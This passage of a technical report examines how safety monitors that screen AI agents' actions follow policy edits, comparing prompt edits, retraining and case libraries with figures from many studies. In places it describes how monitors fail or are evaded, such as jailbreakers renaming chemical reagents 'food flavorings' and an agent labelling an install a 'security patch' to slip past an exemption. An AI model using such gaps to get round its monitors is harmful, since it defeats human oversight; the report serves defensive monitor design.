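Some verdicts may stay the same even after the company's ban has reached every running monitor. The monitor has the new rule in its prompt, but it also learned in training which actions look dangerous, and what it learned can conflict with the rule.

### How a monitor can receive a rule and not use it

A language model computes its verdict from the whole prompt, including the policy and the case, using weights fixed in training. How much the policy affects the verdict depends on how much the policy text helped predict the right answers during training, and often it helped very little.

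Suppose developers train a monitor on 1,000 examples, each pairing a policy with an agent's action. In 950 of them, the right verdict is the same under any of the policies because the action is plainly harmful or harmless. The monitor could get those 95% right without using the policy. Training would mostly teach it to judge by the action alone, and only the other 50 examples would reward it for using the policy.

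A monitor's verdicts can fail to follow the policy text even if every policy in its training data is relevant to its case. If each example of a leaked password comes with a rule against leaking passwords, the monitor can predict the verdict from the leak alone. When an organisation later deletes that rule, the monitor may keep flagging leaked passwords.

Ordinary accuracy tests tend to miss the problem because they usually pair policies with content the way the training data does. A better test keeps the case fixed and changes only the policy.

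### Deleting and reordering rules

Li and colleagues ran such a test on three monitors. Two were versions of Qwen3-4B, a small general-purpose model from Alibaba. One answered directly and the other wrote out its reasoning first. The third monitor was DynaGuard-8B, which Hoover and colleagues had trained to judge conversations against rules that the user supplies. Li and colleagues took cases that broke one or more rules in the policy and removed only those rules, which changed the correct verdict from unsafe to safe.

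Qwen3-4B's verdict changed correctly in 64% of cases, and in 82% when it reasoned first. DynaGuard-8B's verdict changed correctly in only 36%, although it was the only one of the three designed for this task.

DynaGuard-8B did respond when Li and colleagues removed every rule from the policy. Like the other two models, it then called almost everything safe. It therefore seems to have needed some list of rules to flag much content, but the particular rules seem to have made little difference. Li and colleagues suggest that specialised training weakened its ability to reason about policies, while the general models kept that ability.

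If the hypothetical company deleted its ban on installs outside working hours, a monitor with this weakness could keep blocking evening installs, and developers would find nothing in the policy to explain why.

The percentages are less certain than they look because Li and colleagues don't give the number of cases or say whether a case counts as a correct change if the model had already called it safe under the full policy. If such cases count, a monitor would score well on this test just by missing most violations.

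Li and colleagues also have their own monitor to promote, LPG, and they don't report the same figure for it. They do compare the monitors on an altered version of DynaBench, the benchmark that Hoover and colleagues published with DynaGuard. The altered version removes the broken rule from some cases and reorders the rules in others. LPG did about as well on it as DynaGuard-8B, which is twice its size, with 72.2% of cases right against 71.8%. DynaGuard-4B fell from 71.8% on the original benchmark to 59.5% on the altered one, while LPG fell only from 73.9% to 72.2%.

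Reordering the rules is a useful check because it shouldn't change any verdict, unless the policy gives earlier rules priority. On another benchmark, reordering lowered DynaGuard-8B's accuracy from 81.7% to 74.2% and Qwen3-4B's from 75.6% to 72.8%. The version of Qwen3-4B that reasoned first stayed at about 77%, but even its verdicts were consistent only 89% of the time. The accuracy of GuardReasoner-3B, another specialised monitor, rose from 60.7% to 67.1%, but it was the least consistent, at 66%, so many of its verdicts changed arbitrarily.

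An urgent edit can reorder a policy by accident. If someone puts the company's ban at the top of the list, every other rule moves down one place, and verdicts on database queries or file deletions could change too. Adding the ban at the end would leave the other rules where they were, though Li and colleagues didn't test whether that helps.

### Editing the rules for agent actions

The tests in *Jev-Guard* come closer to the company's situation because they use agent actions. The monitor is a classifier with about 2 billion parameters that writes no reasoning. Its two outputs share the weights that process the policy and the action. The safety output returns "safe" or "unsafe". The choice output picks from a list of labels, such as "policy compliant" and "policy violation", by comparing the case with the wording of each label. The researchers froze the weights and edited only the text.

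The test includes 30 actions for which the edit changes the correct verdict and 30 for which it doesn't. In one of the changed cases, an agent emails a public announcement to a partner's address. The old rule allows announcements to go to company or partner addresses, and the new rule allows only company addresses. In the matching unchanged case, the agent sends the same announcement to a company address, which both rules allow.

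| Rule edited | Changed cases on which the choice output was right both before and after |
|---|---|
| Who may receive a message | 6 of 6 |
| Review before publication | 6 of 6 |
| Region where data may be stored | 6 of 6 |
| Authorisation for security work | 3 of 6 |
| How long data may be kept | 0 of 6 |

In total, the choice output was right on 21 of the 30 changed cases and all 30 unchanged ones. The safety output was right on all 30 changed cases but only 24 of the 30 unchanged ones. It had made the same six errors before the edit, so the edit did not cause them.

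All six errors concerned data retention, and they cast doubt on some of the safety output's successes. The edit cut the maximum retention period from 90 days to 30. The choice output still accepted a request to keep data for 90 days. The safety output correctly switched to rejecting that request, but it also rejected a 14-day period under both limits. A monitor that compared the numbers would not accept 90 days and reject 14 under the old limit, so the safety output may have reached the right verdict on the 90-day request for some other reason. A test containing only cases whose correct verdict changed would have given it a perfect score.

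In *Jev-Guard*'s design, a separate permission check, rather than either output, decides whether the action runs, and this check doesn't receive the edited rule. The separation is sensible because an agent may have to save a phishing email for an authorised investigation, and a verdict that the email is harmful shouldn't automatically stop it. But an edit to one of the tree's rules can then change the monitor's diagnosis without stopping any action. To enforce the ban, the company would also have to change the default policy or the explicit limits that the permission check uses.

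The researchers also edited the list of categories from which the choice output picks, and tested each version on 24 actions. The output got 23 right with the original list and all 24 after they added a category. The number correct fell to 20 when they renamed categories, 16 when they merged categories, and 12 when they deleted one and gave instructions for where its cases should go. It fell to 18 when they reversed the order of the list, although every category kept its meaning.

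After a category was split, the monitor also got 20 out of 24 cases right, but it got all four cases affected by the split wrong. The old category "credential access" became "password file access" and "API token access". When an agent read a file called passwords_0.json, the monitor called this a "benign workspace action" instead of putting it in either new category. If the company split "package install" into product dependencies and developer tools, some installs could likewise end up in neither category.

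Since *Jev-Guard* uses a tree to find the rules for each case, an edit to the tree can also lead the monitor to the wrong rules. On 200 test cases, the monitor originally found the right set of rules for 190. Reversing the order of the branches or moving one set of rules to the top changed nothing. Adding a level of grouping reduced the number to 172, and all the new errors were in cybersecurity, where the number fell from 40 out of 50 to 22. Someone tidying up the policy during an incident could cause such errors without changing the wording of any rule.

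In 41 cases about legal and platform rules, the monitor found the right set of rules every time but gave the right safety verdict in only 18. With all the policies in one long prompt, it got 33 right. *Jev-Guard* doesn't establish the cause of the wrong verdicts, which could be missing context, faulty labels or habits learned in training.

These are very small tests of one small model, so they are better evidence of which failures can happen than of how often they happen. Even if the cases were independent, 30 correct answers out of 30 would be consistent with a true error rate of around 10%. The cases are not independent, because the six under each rule are close variants of each other. When the researchers allowed for this, the plausible range for the choice output's 70% was 30% to 100%. All four split failures also involved credentials.

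### Policies with many interacting rules

A company's policy usually has many rules, and a new rule may depend on others. Zhang and colleagues tested monitors on such policies with 1,000 invented conversations between a user and a chatbot, each paired with three policies of increasing difficulty. The monitor had to list every rule the chatbot had broken, typically five to seven.

| Level | What the policy contains | Average number of rules | GPT-5.5, exact set | Claude Opus 4.7, exact set |
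|---|---|---|---|---|
| L0 | Rules that the monitor can check one by one | 16 | 54.0% | 58.1% |
| L1 | The L0 rules, plus exceptions and conditions | 29 | 35.3% | 30.4% |
| L2 | A similar structure rewritten in fictional concepts | 33 | 12.9% | 13.7% |

At L0, the policy includes rules on the conversation's topic that don't apply to it, to catch monitors that only match words. At L1, exceptions and conditions can reverse the verdict a basic rule would give. L2 uses fictional terms, so a model can't rely on what it already knows about topics such as privacy or fraud and has to learn the definitions from the policy.

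An exact match is much harder to achieve than a correct yes-or-no verdict. If a chatbot breaks six rules and the monitor lists five, the monitor scores zero on exact match, although it would still have blocked the conversation. Small error rates also add up, as in OpenAI's test with several policies at once. A monitor that was right about each rule 96% of the time, independently, would get all 16 rules right in 52% of cases and all 29 right in 31%. The scores for GPT-5.5 therefore don't mean that a monitor built on it would let through half of all violations.

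Zhang and colleagues also report how far the model's lists differed from the correct ones, so the error rate per rule can be estimated. For GPT-5.5 it is roughly 4% at L0, 4% at L1 and 7 to 8% at L2. On this estimate, much of the fall from L0 to L1 could be due to longer policies, whereas the unfamiliar concepts at L2 made the model about twice as likely to get a rule wrong. Wrong labels may also account for some of the errors. The labels came from a majority vote of three models, and experts agreed with a reviewed sample over 90% of the time. If 1% of the labels were wrong, a perfect monitor would match the full list in only about 72% of L2 cases.

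Exceptions were still the largest source of errors for most models at L1. A common mistake was to apply an exception because one phrase resembled its condition, while missing other details that ruled it out. The company's exemption for approved security patches could lead to the same mistake. An agent that describes an install as a "security patch" might get it through, even if the security team never approved the release.

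Models made a similar error with simple rules. GPT-5.5 sometimes flagged the chatbot for a statement that the chatbot had only attributed to someone else or had denied. At L2, GPT-5.5 sometimes listed a condition as a broken rule instead of using it to decide whether another rule applied.

More reasoning helped mostly with the harder policies. On a looser score that tolerates a few wrong rules, GPT-5.5 scored 5.5 points higher at L1 and 14.5 points higher at L2 on its highest reasoning setting than on its lowest, with little difference at L0. On a smaller set of cases, letting Claude Opus 4.7 work through the policy inside Claude Code raised its exact matches from 33.3% to 41.1% at L1, but only from 19.4% to 20.4% at L2.

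Another approach is to ask the model about one rule at a time, along with any exceptions and conditions that bear on it. This raised GPT-5.5's exact matches at L1 from 35.3% to 51.5%, and those of the larger gpt-oss-safeguard model from 2.0% to 42.3%. However, GPT-5.5 did slightly worse at the other two levels, and the method takes 29 calls for an average L1 policy instead of one. Someone must also work out which exceptions belong with which rules. The method may be worth using for a single new ban, because the company could check the ban and its exemption in a separate call and leave the rest of the policy as it is.

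DynaGuard-8B did badly here as well. Even with one rule at a time, it found the exact set in only 6.5% of L0 cases and almost none at the higher levels. Zhang and colleagues weren't proposing a rival monitor, so their result supports Li and colleagues' doubts, although it doesn't show that the cause is the same.

The results cover GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 but not the newer models that OpenAI and Anthropic have released since, which may do better. There is also no human score on the same task, so it's hard to tell how far the models fall short of a competent human reviewer. Each conversation has a different policy at each level, so the benchmark measures how well a monitor applies new text, but not whether its verdict changes when somebody edits one rule.

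### Training on policies that require opposite verdicts

If a monitor learned to neglect the policy because it could predict most verdicts without it, developers can add training examples that pair the same case with two policies, one that permits it and one that forbids it. A monitor that ignores the policy gives the same answer both times, so it gets one of the two wrong.

Song and colleagues tested whether monitors follow policy changes when judging images. Their benchmark has 2,000 questions about 265 pictures, so each picture appears under seven or eight different sets of rules. A medical photograph might be acceptable under a policy for health education and forbidden under one for a family site. The researchers take every pair of questions about the same picture and the same kind of risk that have opposite correct answers, and count a pair as correct only if the monitor gets both right.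 They calculate the share of correct pairs for each combination of picture and risk, then average these shares to get a Policy Shift Score.

A monitor can do reasonably well on ordinary measures and still have a very low Policy Shift Score. GuardReasoner-VL-3B scored 3.2, despite an F1 of 59.2. F1 is a score out of 100 that combines the share of violations a monitor catches with the share of its alarms that are justified. Larger models had higher Policy Shift Scores, but size alone wasn't enough for a high one. Qwen2.5-VL scored 4.8 with 7 billion parameters and 27.4 with 72 billion. The best general model in the comparison, Gemini 3 Flash, scored 50.6.

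The company could use the same idea by running each of its 40 changed cases under both the old and the new policy. A monitor that blocks every install would get all 40 right under the new policy and none under the old one, so it would have perfect fidelity without getting any pair right.

Song and colleagues trained their own monitor, PolicyShiftGuard, in two stages. In the first, they shuffled the order and names of the rules so that it couldn't rely on a rule's position. In the second, they used pairs with opposite verdicts and added a penalty to the training objective:

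penalty = max(0, m − (s₁ − s₂))

Here s₁ is the model's score for answering "violation" under the policy that forbids the image, s₂ is its score for the same answer under the policy that permits it, and m is the gap the developers want between them. If m is 1, s₁ is 2.0 and s₂ is 1.6, the gap is 0.4 and the penalty is 0.6. Because the image is the same in both cases, training can reduce the penalty only by making the model respond differently to the two policies.

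The 7-billion-parameter version reached a Policy Shift Score of 72.1, against 4.8 for the model it started from. This gain depended on the penalty. When Song and colleagues trained on the same kind of paired examples without it, the monitor's F1 score fell from 72.9 after the first stage to 59.2. With the penalty, it rose to 76.9. Extra examples of opposed policies can therefore make a monitor worse if the training treats each one separately.

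Shuffling the rules was not enough either. It raised the larger monitor's F1 by 7.2 points, but its Policy Shift Score on policies unlike those in its training fell by 9.7 points. The second stage raised that score from 57.5 to 70.4 but lowered the score on familiar types of policy from 83.1 to 73.8. Developers who expect frequent rule changes might accept that tradeoff, but it worsens performance on rules that stay the same.

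PolicyShiftGuard-7B still did worse under new types of policy than under familiar ones, answering 69.9% of questions correctly compared with 86.3%, while people did about equally well on both. Gemini 3 Flash answered 78.3% of the questions about new policies correctly without this training, though it did worse on the paired score. Many models also had more trouble with regulated goods, brand safety and privacy than with nudity or violence, probably because those verdicts depend on smaller details and more precise exceptions.

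Song and colleagues found that their monitor did worse when trained to reason before answering, with an F1 of 64.6 instead of 76.9. Reasoning did help the general models that they tested without special training, as it did in the test by Li and colleagues. With reasoning, Qwen3.5-4B's paired score rose from 4.4 to 17.8, but its average time per verdict rose from under 0.1 seconds to 20. Reasoning therefore seems to partly make up for a lack of special training, but it isn't necessarily useful once a monitor has had that training.

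The monitor in *SingGuard* judges both text and images, and its training data includes the same content under many edited policies. The developers broaden a rule, narrow it or add an exemption, then recalculate the correct label. They also include edits that don't change the verdict and new rules that don't apply to the case. Without these, a monitor could learn that any policy edit changes the verdict.

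*SingGuard* also describes how a monitor's reasoning can fail. If the monitor writes "safe" or "unsafe" before explaining itself, the explanation may just justify that first word. The developers tried to prevent this during reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers. They based the reward on the final verdict and left the first word out of the update, so that the monitor could earn the reward by correcting an early mistake. On cases with changing rules, the monitor's slow mode, which checks the policy rule by rule, was right 74.2% of the time. This is a clear improvement on the 64.7% for the general model Qwen3-VL-8B, but it still leaves about one verdict in four wrong.

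For agents, the closest example is a dataset that Feng, Ding and colleagues (2026) built in *AdaGuard*. Each of its nearly 11,000 training examples pairs a record of what an agent did with a policy of 1 to 100 rules. In some examples, the researchers kept the record and changed a permission, threshold or exception in the policy. In others, they kept the policy and changed a fact, such as whether the user had authorised the action. Such facts can be subtle. For example, an agent whose tool call failed has broken a rule against attempting the operation but not a rule against completing it.

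Feng and colleagues' 4-billion-parameter monitor, AdaGuard, was right on 89.3% of the test cases from this dataset, compared with 59.0% for the model it started from and 64.1% for DynaGuard-8B. On DynaBench, DynaGuard-8B did better, scoring 80.1% to AdaGuard's 71.8%. Each monitor was at least 16 points less accurate on the other's benchmark than on its own. AdaGuard's test and training examples came from the same process, so its accuracy would probably be lower than 89.3% at a company with its own policies and tools. AdaGuard also judges records of what an agent has already done, while the company's monitor has to decide before an install runs.

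Developers do the training in advance, so none of this slows an urgent edit. But it does mean a company shouldn't choose a monitor only because its developers say it accepts custom policies, since DynaGuard accepts them too.

### Which kinds of edit monitors follow

The edits that worked most reliably in these tests set a new limit that can be checked from the action itself, such as who may receive a message or where data may be stored. The company's ban is such a limit, because the install command usually shows which registry it uses.

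The exemption for approved patches is riskier. Exceptions caused many of the errors at L1, and this one depends on an approval that may not appear in the install command. That is another reason to name the approved releases and their versions in the rule.

A monitor like *Jev-Guard* is poorly suited to handling changes to numeric limits. If the company raises the minimum age of a package from 7 days to 30, ordinary software can look up the release date and check whether the package is old enough. The software can then pass the result to the monitor or block the install without calling the monitor.

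If the company splits a category, it needs test cases for each new part, since the unaffected cases can hide a complete failure. Deleting a rule is also risky if the monitor has learned to treat the forbidden conduct as dangerous in general. Replacing the rule with a sentence that explicitly permits the conduct might help, because the prompt would then contradict the old verdict. None of these studies compares that with deletion, but the company could try both versions on its changed cases in a few minutes.

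## Retraining a monitor on regenerated data

Retraining is slower than editing a prompt, but it can correct verdicts that the edited text leaves wrong.

Suppose the company's monitor is a classifier trained on 100,000 labelled agent actions. After the company amends its rules and approves the ban's wording, retraining might take 48 hours. The table breaks down these assumed hours.

| Step | Hours | What sets the duration |
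|---|---|---|
| Generate and filter new examples | 6 | How much variety the monitor needs, and how many labels people check |
| Find and relabel old examples | 10 | The size of the old training set, and how easy it is to search |
| Train | 6 | The size of the model, the amount of data and the chips available |
| Set the threshold | 1 | Whether a labelled sample of ordinary actions already exists |
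| Test, correct the data and train again | 17 | The number of failed attempts |
| Deploy in stages | 8 | How long the company watches each stage |

Published times for these steps are hard to find. *BabelSafe* describes the training setup for its monitor, one pass through roughly 80,000 examples on eight A100 data-centre chips, but does not give the duration. A run of that size probably takes hours rather than days, so preparing the data could easily take longer than the training.

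### From written rules to examples

Anthropic uses this method for the classifiers that guard its Claude chatbots. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes how to train them to stop jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get harmful information past a model's safeguards. These classifiers classify conversations, so the results may not apply to monitoring agent actions.

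The process starts with a "constitution", a list of harmful and harmless categories in ordinary language. The one for chemical weapons, for example, lists help with acquiring restricted chemicals as harmful and explanations of high-school chemistry as harmless. A language model that hasn't been trained to refuse harmful requests writes queries for each category, along with both harmful and harmless answers. Another model filters out accidental refusals. The developers multiply the examples by translating them, paraphrasing them and rewriting them in the style of known jailbreaks. Finally, they add ordinary harmless conversations and fine-tune the classifiers on the whole set.

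For the company's ban, the forbidden category would be installs from public registries, and the permitted categories would be approved patches and installs from the internal mirror. Each forbidden example should have a close permitted counterpart, such as the same command with the mirror's address. Otherwise the monitor could learn to block anything that looks like an install.

Generated harmless examples also help classifiers catch violations. Adding them improved the classifiers' robustness to jailbreaks by over 40%, even though the training data already included ordinary harmless conversations. Sharma and colleagues think these examples helped the classifiers separate harmful from harmless content, which matters because the developers set the blocking threshold to limit false alarms.

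Training examples close to the boundary can also make a monitor worse if their labels are unreliable. In preliminary experiments, some supposedly harmless examples from automated attacks were too similar to the forbidden categories, so the developers left that data out of their later classifiers. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, which announced the successor system, still lists examples targeted at the boundary as future work.

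*BARRED* (2026) goes further and trains a monitor entirely on generated data, starting from a policy definition and a few unlabelled examples. It reports that the resulting small models were more accurate than much larger general ones. It names diversity and faithfulness as the main difficulties, and both would affect the company. A model asked for 5,000 install commands may produce thousands of near copies, and it may label a patch as approved when nobody has approved it.

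### Old examples that contradict the new rule

Adding new examples may have little effect if the old ones stay in the training set. Suppose 2,000 of the company's 100,000 examples show installs from public registries, all labelled as permitted. The company adds 500 similar installs labelled as forbidden. A classifier that can't tell the two groups apart gives them all the same probability p of being forbidden, and standard training minimises this loss:

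loss = −500 log p − 2,000 log(1 − p)

The minimum is at p = 500/2,500 = 0.2. If the monitor blocks actions that score above 0.5, it will keep permitting all of these installs. The company would need more than 2,000 new examples to outweigh the old ones. It could instead lower the threshold below 0.2, but the monitor would then also block every unrelated action that scores above the new threshold.

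The outcome can be worse if the old and new examples look different. The old ones come from real logs, while a model wrote the new ones, probably with tidier commands and invented package names. The classifier could then fit both sets of labels by blocking tidy installs and permitting messy ones. It would do well on a generated test set but fail on live traffic, so the test set needs real commands.

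To find the contradictory examples, the company could give a prompt-conditioned monitor the new policy and look for verdicts that differ from the stored labels. At 13 seconds an example, with twenty checks running at once, checking all 100,000 would take 18 hours. A text search that narrowed them down to 5,000 likely installs would cut this to under an hour, but it could miss installs that run through scripts. If it missed 100 of these, the company would correct 95% of the contradictory labels, but the monitor might still learn that scripted installs are allowed.

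Xu, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *SAFEVISION*, automated a similar clean-up for an image monitor. After each round of training, GPT-4o examined the monitor's mistakes and amended the policy if they involved content that no category covered. Four models, including the monitor, then voted on whether each training image fitted its category under the amended definitions. The researchers retrained the monitor on the images that scored above a threshold. The monitor's vote counted for more in later rounds. The increasing weight makes sense if the monitor is improving, but a monitor trained on the old definitions could also vote to keep examples that reflect them.

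Relabelling an example is usually better than dropping it, because the monitor can then learn from a real case of what the company wants to change, such as an old install now labelled as forbidden.

The contradiction disappears if the monitor receives the policy as part of its input. For example, Song and colleagues trained their image monitor on 1,908 opposed pairs, which don't conflict because each label comes with its own policy. A company with this kind of monitor could keep its old examples and labels, as long as it stored each example with the policy version that produced its label. It would then add copies that pair the same actions with the new policy.

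### Training, setting the threshold and testing

The company can continue training its current monitor or start again from a general model. Continuing is quicker because it needs fewer examples, but the current monitor's weights already encode the old rule.

Starting again may give better results than continuing to train the old classifier. Sharma and colleagues compared three versions of Claude 3.5 Haiku as starting points for a classifier. The version with only its initial training on text worked better than those further trained to be harmless or helpful. They suggest that the further training had taught broader ideas of harm, such as that all discussion of explosives is harmful, and that these conflicted with their narrower definition. They did not test starting again against continuing from an older version of the same classifier, but an old rule about packages could interfere in a similar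 way.

After training, the developers choose a threshold, the score above which the classifier blocks. They have to choose it again after each retraining because the scores can shift. Sharma and colleagues tried many combinations of thresholds for their two classifiers, one for the user's messages and one for the chatbot's answers. They chose the combination that caught the most jailbreaks within fixed limits on false alarms. One limit allowed the false alarm rate on real multi-turn conversations to rise by at most half a percentage point.

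Such limits make a large difference. An early prototype, tuned mainly to resist attacks, refused about 44% of Claude.ai traffic. The later version, with additional harmless categories, new thresholds and other improvements, raised the refusal rate by only 0.38 percentage points.

Sharma and colleagues recommend tests that can reveal whether a new version has become weak against one kind of attack while improving overall. They also found a bug in the surrounding software that let through up to 128 tokens of an answer after the classifier had flagged it. Testing the classifier alone would have missed this bug, so the company should also check that a "forbidden" verdict actually stops the install.

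### Anthropic's claims about fast adaptation

Sharma and colleagues write that updating the constitution lets them adapt rapidly to new threats. They also say they quickly adapted the classifiers to weaknesses they noticed during development, without collecting data by hand. Anthropic's announcement, *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), makes a similar claim about new attacks. Neither source reports how many hours this takes.

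Sharma and colleagues trained classifiers on two constitutions, one covering chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and one covering only chemical weapons. This shows only that developers can reuse the process for another set of rules. The experiments didn't test an amended rule, which would require comparing verdicts on the same cases before and after the amendment. The two systems also differed in their underlying model, amount of data and training settings.

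The researchers came closest to testing a rule change in a preliminary experiment with exceptions. They found harmless topics that one version of the classifiers tended to refuse, added those topics to the harmless categories and retrained. This reduced false alarms, but they don't report by how much or how long the work took.

A public demonstration in February 2025 could have provided such a time. Nobody got past the classifiers on all eight questions in the first five days, but four participants did on the sixth and seventh. Anthropic left the classifiers unchanged throughout so that people could attack a fixed target. The company says that in real use it could watch for suspicious users and update the classifiers if it found a weakness.

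The successor, *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, January 2026), still trained classifiers on data generated from a constitution and mainly changed how they judge a conversation. The older system judged the user's message and the chatbot's answer separately, so attackers could get past it by having the chatbot refer to chemical reagents as "food flavorings". The new one judges each answer together with the conversation that led to it.

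To save computing, the system first screens all traffic with a linear probe, a very small classifier that uses the internal activations Claude has already computed while writing its answer. The system sends suspicious exchanges to a larger classifier and combines the two scores. According to Anthropic, the added computing fell from 23.7% to about 1%, and refusals on harmless queries fell to 0.05%.

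This design gives developers more to update when a rule changes. If they retrain only the larger classifier, the probe may not pass on the newly forbidden material, as with the small classifiers that OpenAI places in front of Safety Reasoner. At least the probe is cheap to train. In its simplest form it computes

p = σ(Wᵀψ + b)

where ψ holds Claude's activations, σ converts the result into a probability, and W and b are the only numbers that training adjusts. But a probe depends on one model's activations, so developers would probably have to retrain it whenever they replaced the model it guards, even if no rule had changed.

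### A simulated rule update

*BabelSafe* comes closer to measuring what retraining adds to new policy text. Its monitor BabelGuard-7B, which judges chatbot queries and answers, receives the rules as input but has also been trained on examples of them. The researchers withheld a random 10% of the rules, along with their examples, from the first stage of training. In a second stage, they trained the monitor on the withheld rules and mixed in about five examples from each earlier rule to preserve its performance on those rules.

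The table shows results for cases about the withheld rules. "Refined" queries phrase a violation in professional or bureaucratic language, and their permitted counterparts mention the same harmful subjects for a safe purpose.

| | No rule text, before training on the rule | Rule text, before training on it | Rule text, after training on it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple violations caught | 65% | 77% | 99% |
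| Refined violations caught | 56% | 72% | 96% |
| Violating answers caught | 27% | 42% | 50% |
| Simple permitted queries flagged | 16% | 9% | 5% |
| Refined permitted queries flagged | 6% | 4% | 18% |

Training on the withheld rules helped the monitor catch violations. Without the rule text, it had missed 44% of refined violations. Giving it the text let it catch about a third of these, and adding training raised that to about nine-tenths.

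Retraining also made the monitor flag 18% of the refined permitted queries, up from 4%. These queries resemble violations, so the rate would be much lower on ordinary traffic. But the company's approved patches also resemble violations, so the monitor could over-block them too.

The gain was much smaller for chatbot answers, which the researchers had left out of the training data. For queries, the training and test examples came from the same templates, so results on live queries would probably be below 99%. Training a monitor on one form of a violation may do little to help it catch another. For example, a monitor trained only on direct install commands may miss installs that run through a script.

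The withheld rules were also new to the monitor, so none of its earlier training examples contradicted them. The company's update would be harder because its training set contains thousands of installs labelled under the old rule. The experiment also doesn't show whether the update made the monitor worse at applying the earlier rules. After the update, it did about as well on them as on the new ones, but there is no score from before the update to compare with.

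### Which examples to retrain on

When time is short, the company may be able to label only a few hundred examples, so it matters which ones it chooses. *DriftGuard* (Xin, Cai and colleagues, 2026) compared two ways of choosing examples for a toxic-comment monitor. The study covered changing traffic, in which people find new ways to be abusive while the definition of abuse stays the same.

Each update used 800 recent examples. One method picked them at random, balanced between toxic and harmless comments. The other aimed for a mix of 35% toxic comments that the monitor was likely to miss, 25% identity attacks it was likely to miss, 25% harmless comments it was likely to flag, and 15% comments it was unsure about.

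| Toxic comments caught | No update | Random examples | Selected examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Later comments from the same source | 84.5% | 85.0% | 87.8% |
| Hate speech written to be difficult to detect | 71.1% | 81.7% | 85.2% |

Selected examples did better in both tests, by about 3 percentage points. Some of the larger gain over no update on the difficult set may come from the threshold alone. Xin and colleagues reset the threshold on recent data for the updated monitors, aiming to catch 85% of toxic comments, but left the old monitor with a threshold based on its original data.

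Their other figures support this and imply that the share of harmless comments wrongly flagged rose from about 63% to 71%. Macro F1, which combines performance on toxic and harmless comments, hardly changed. The company should therefore try a new threshold on its old monitor before crediting an improvement to retraining, although changing the threshold won't teach the monitor to distinguish a public registry from the mirror.

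For the ban, the most useful examples would probably be the public installs that the old monitor permits most confidently and the approved patches that a first retrained version wrongly blocks. Someone has to label both under the new rule first. Xin and colleagues used labels whose meaning didn't change, and they list policy changes among the real-world conditions they didn't test.

### Weighing delay against fidelity

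Suppose an edited prompt takes effect immediately and reaches 75% fidelity, close to what BabelGuard-7B achieved on queries from the rule text alone. Retraining takes 48 hours and reaches 90%. The company's monitor receives 50 changed cases an hour and gets all of them wrong until it has either update.

The monitor makes 12.5 errors an hour with the edited prompt. With retraining alone, it makes 50 an hour for 48 hours, or 2,400 in total, and 5 an hour after that. The company could also edit the prompt first and switch to the retrained monitor when it is ready.

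| Time since the decision | Edit only | Retrain only | Edit, then retrain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 48 hours | 600 | 2,400 | 600 |
| One week | 2,100 | 3,000 | 1,200 |
| 288 hours (12 days) | 3,600 | 3,600 | 1,800 |
| 30 days | 9,000 | 5,760 | 3,960 |

Retraining alone catches up with editing after 12 days. If D is the delay for retraining, fₑ the fidelity of the edited prompt and fᵣ the fidelity of the retrained monitor, the two are level after

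t = fᵣD / (fᵣ − fₑ)

With the company's figures, this is 0.9 × 48 / 0.15 = 288 hours. The number of changed cases per hour isn't in the formula because it affects both routes equally. The result depends heavily on the gap in fidelity, as the next table shows.

| Assumption changed | Time until retraining alone catches up |
|---|---|
| Retraining takes 12 hours | 3 days |
| Retraining takes a week | 42 days |
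| The edited prompt reaches 60% | 6 days |
| The edited prompt reaches 85% | 36 days |
| The retrained monitor reaches 80% | 32 days |
| The retrained monitor reaches 95% | 9.5 days |

If the edited prompt is as accurate as the retrained monitor, retraining never catches up. The company can measure the edited prompt's accuracy on its 40 changed cases within an hour, but 40 cases are too few to reliably distinguish 75% from 85%. That difference alone increases the time retraining takes to catch up from 12 days to 36.

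The calculation also assumes a steady flow of changed cases. Developers may update their agents' instructions, and the agents will then attempt fewer forbidden installs. If the number of changed cases halved every 48 hours, editing alone would lead to about 870 errors in total, and retraining alone to about 1,900. Retraining's total would always stay higher because half the changed cases would arrive before the retrained monitor was ready.

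Errors on unchanged cases could reverse the result too. Once it is live, the retrained monitor makes 7.5 fewer errors an hour on changed cases than the edited prompt. But the company's monitor also judges 9,950 unchanged cases an hour. If retraining made it wrong on an additional 0.08% of those, the advantage would disappear. Researchers call a case that goes from right to wrong a negative flip.

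Editing the prompt first looks best in the table, but a company whose only monitor is a trained classifier would need a second, prompt-conditioned monitor to cover the two days. It could limit the extra cost by sending only installs to that monitor, if it could identify them reliably.

A working edit also reduces the number of errors made during each extra day of retraining from 1,080 to 180. The company could therefore reasonably spend another day checking the relabelled examples, or hold off training if it expects to revise the ban within the week.

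## Updating a monitor without changing its prompt or its main weights

Some monitors store their policy outside both the prompt and the main model, as a library of past verdicts, a small correction layer on top of a trained classifier, or a set of vectors for each rule. Changing any of these is faster than retraining the whole monitor. The evidence comes from content moderation and chatbot safety, so it is uncertain how well these methods would work on agent actions.

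### Case libraries

A monitor with a case library compares each new case with similar past cases that people have labelled. To change a rule, people change the labels. Chen, Shen and colleagues (2024) built an early version at Meta called *Class-RAG*, which retrieves similar examples from a library before it judges a message. They call editing the library "semantic hotfixing" because it corrects verdicts on one kind of content without any training. They also report that performance rose as the library grew.

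*Classification is a RAG problem* (Willats, Pennington and colleagues, 2025) describes a hate speech monitor that retrieves passages of the written policy instead of past cases. The paper reports that the monitor was about as accurate as leading commercial systems. But a language model still has to apply the retrieved text, so this method has the same weakness as an edited prompt.

CaseLaw does not use a language model to make the final decision. Lu and colleagues, mostly at the Chinese social media company Xiaohongshu, trained a model called NoteCap to summarise posts. Each summary contains quoted evidence and the post's main claim, topic, subtopic and style of expression. A second model turns the summary into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for posts with similar meanings. Both models stay fixed when the policy changes.

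The system then finds the 16 labelled posts, or precedents, whose embeddings are closest to the new one. Precedent i gets one vote for its current label if

sᵢ ≥ τᵢ

where sᵢ is its similarity to the new post and τᵢ is its own threshold. The label with the most votes wins, and average similarity breaks ties. If no precedent reaches its threshold, the post goes to a human. The developers set higher thresholds for precedents whose risk is only implied, so that these don't get a vote on harmless posts that look a little like them.

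Suppose the hypothetical company's monitor works this way, and an agent asks to install an ordinary library from a public registry. Eleven of the 16 nearest precedents reach their thresholds. Nine of these are ordinary public installs and two are approved security patches.

| State of the library | Votes to permit | Votes to forbid | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the ban | 11 | 0 | Permitted |
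| All nine ordinary installs relabelled | 2 | 9 | Forbidden |
| Five of the nine relabelled | 6 | 5 | Permitted |

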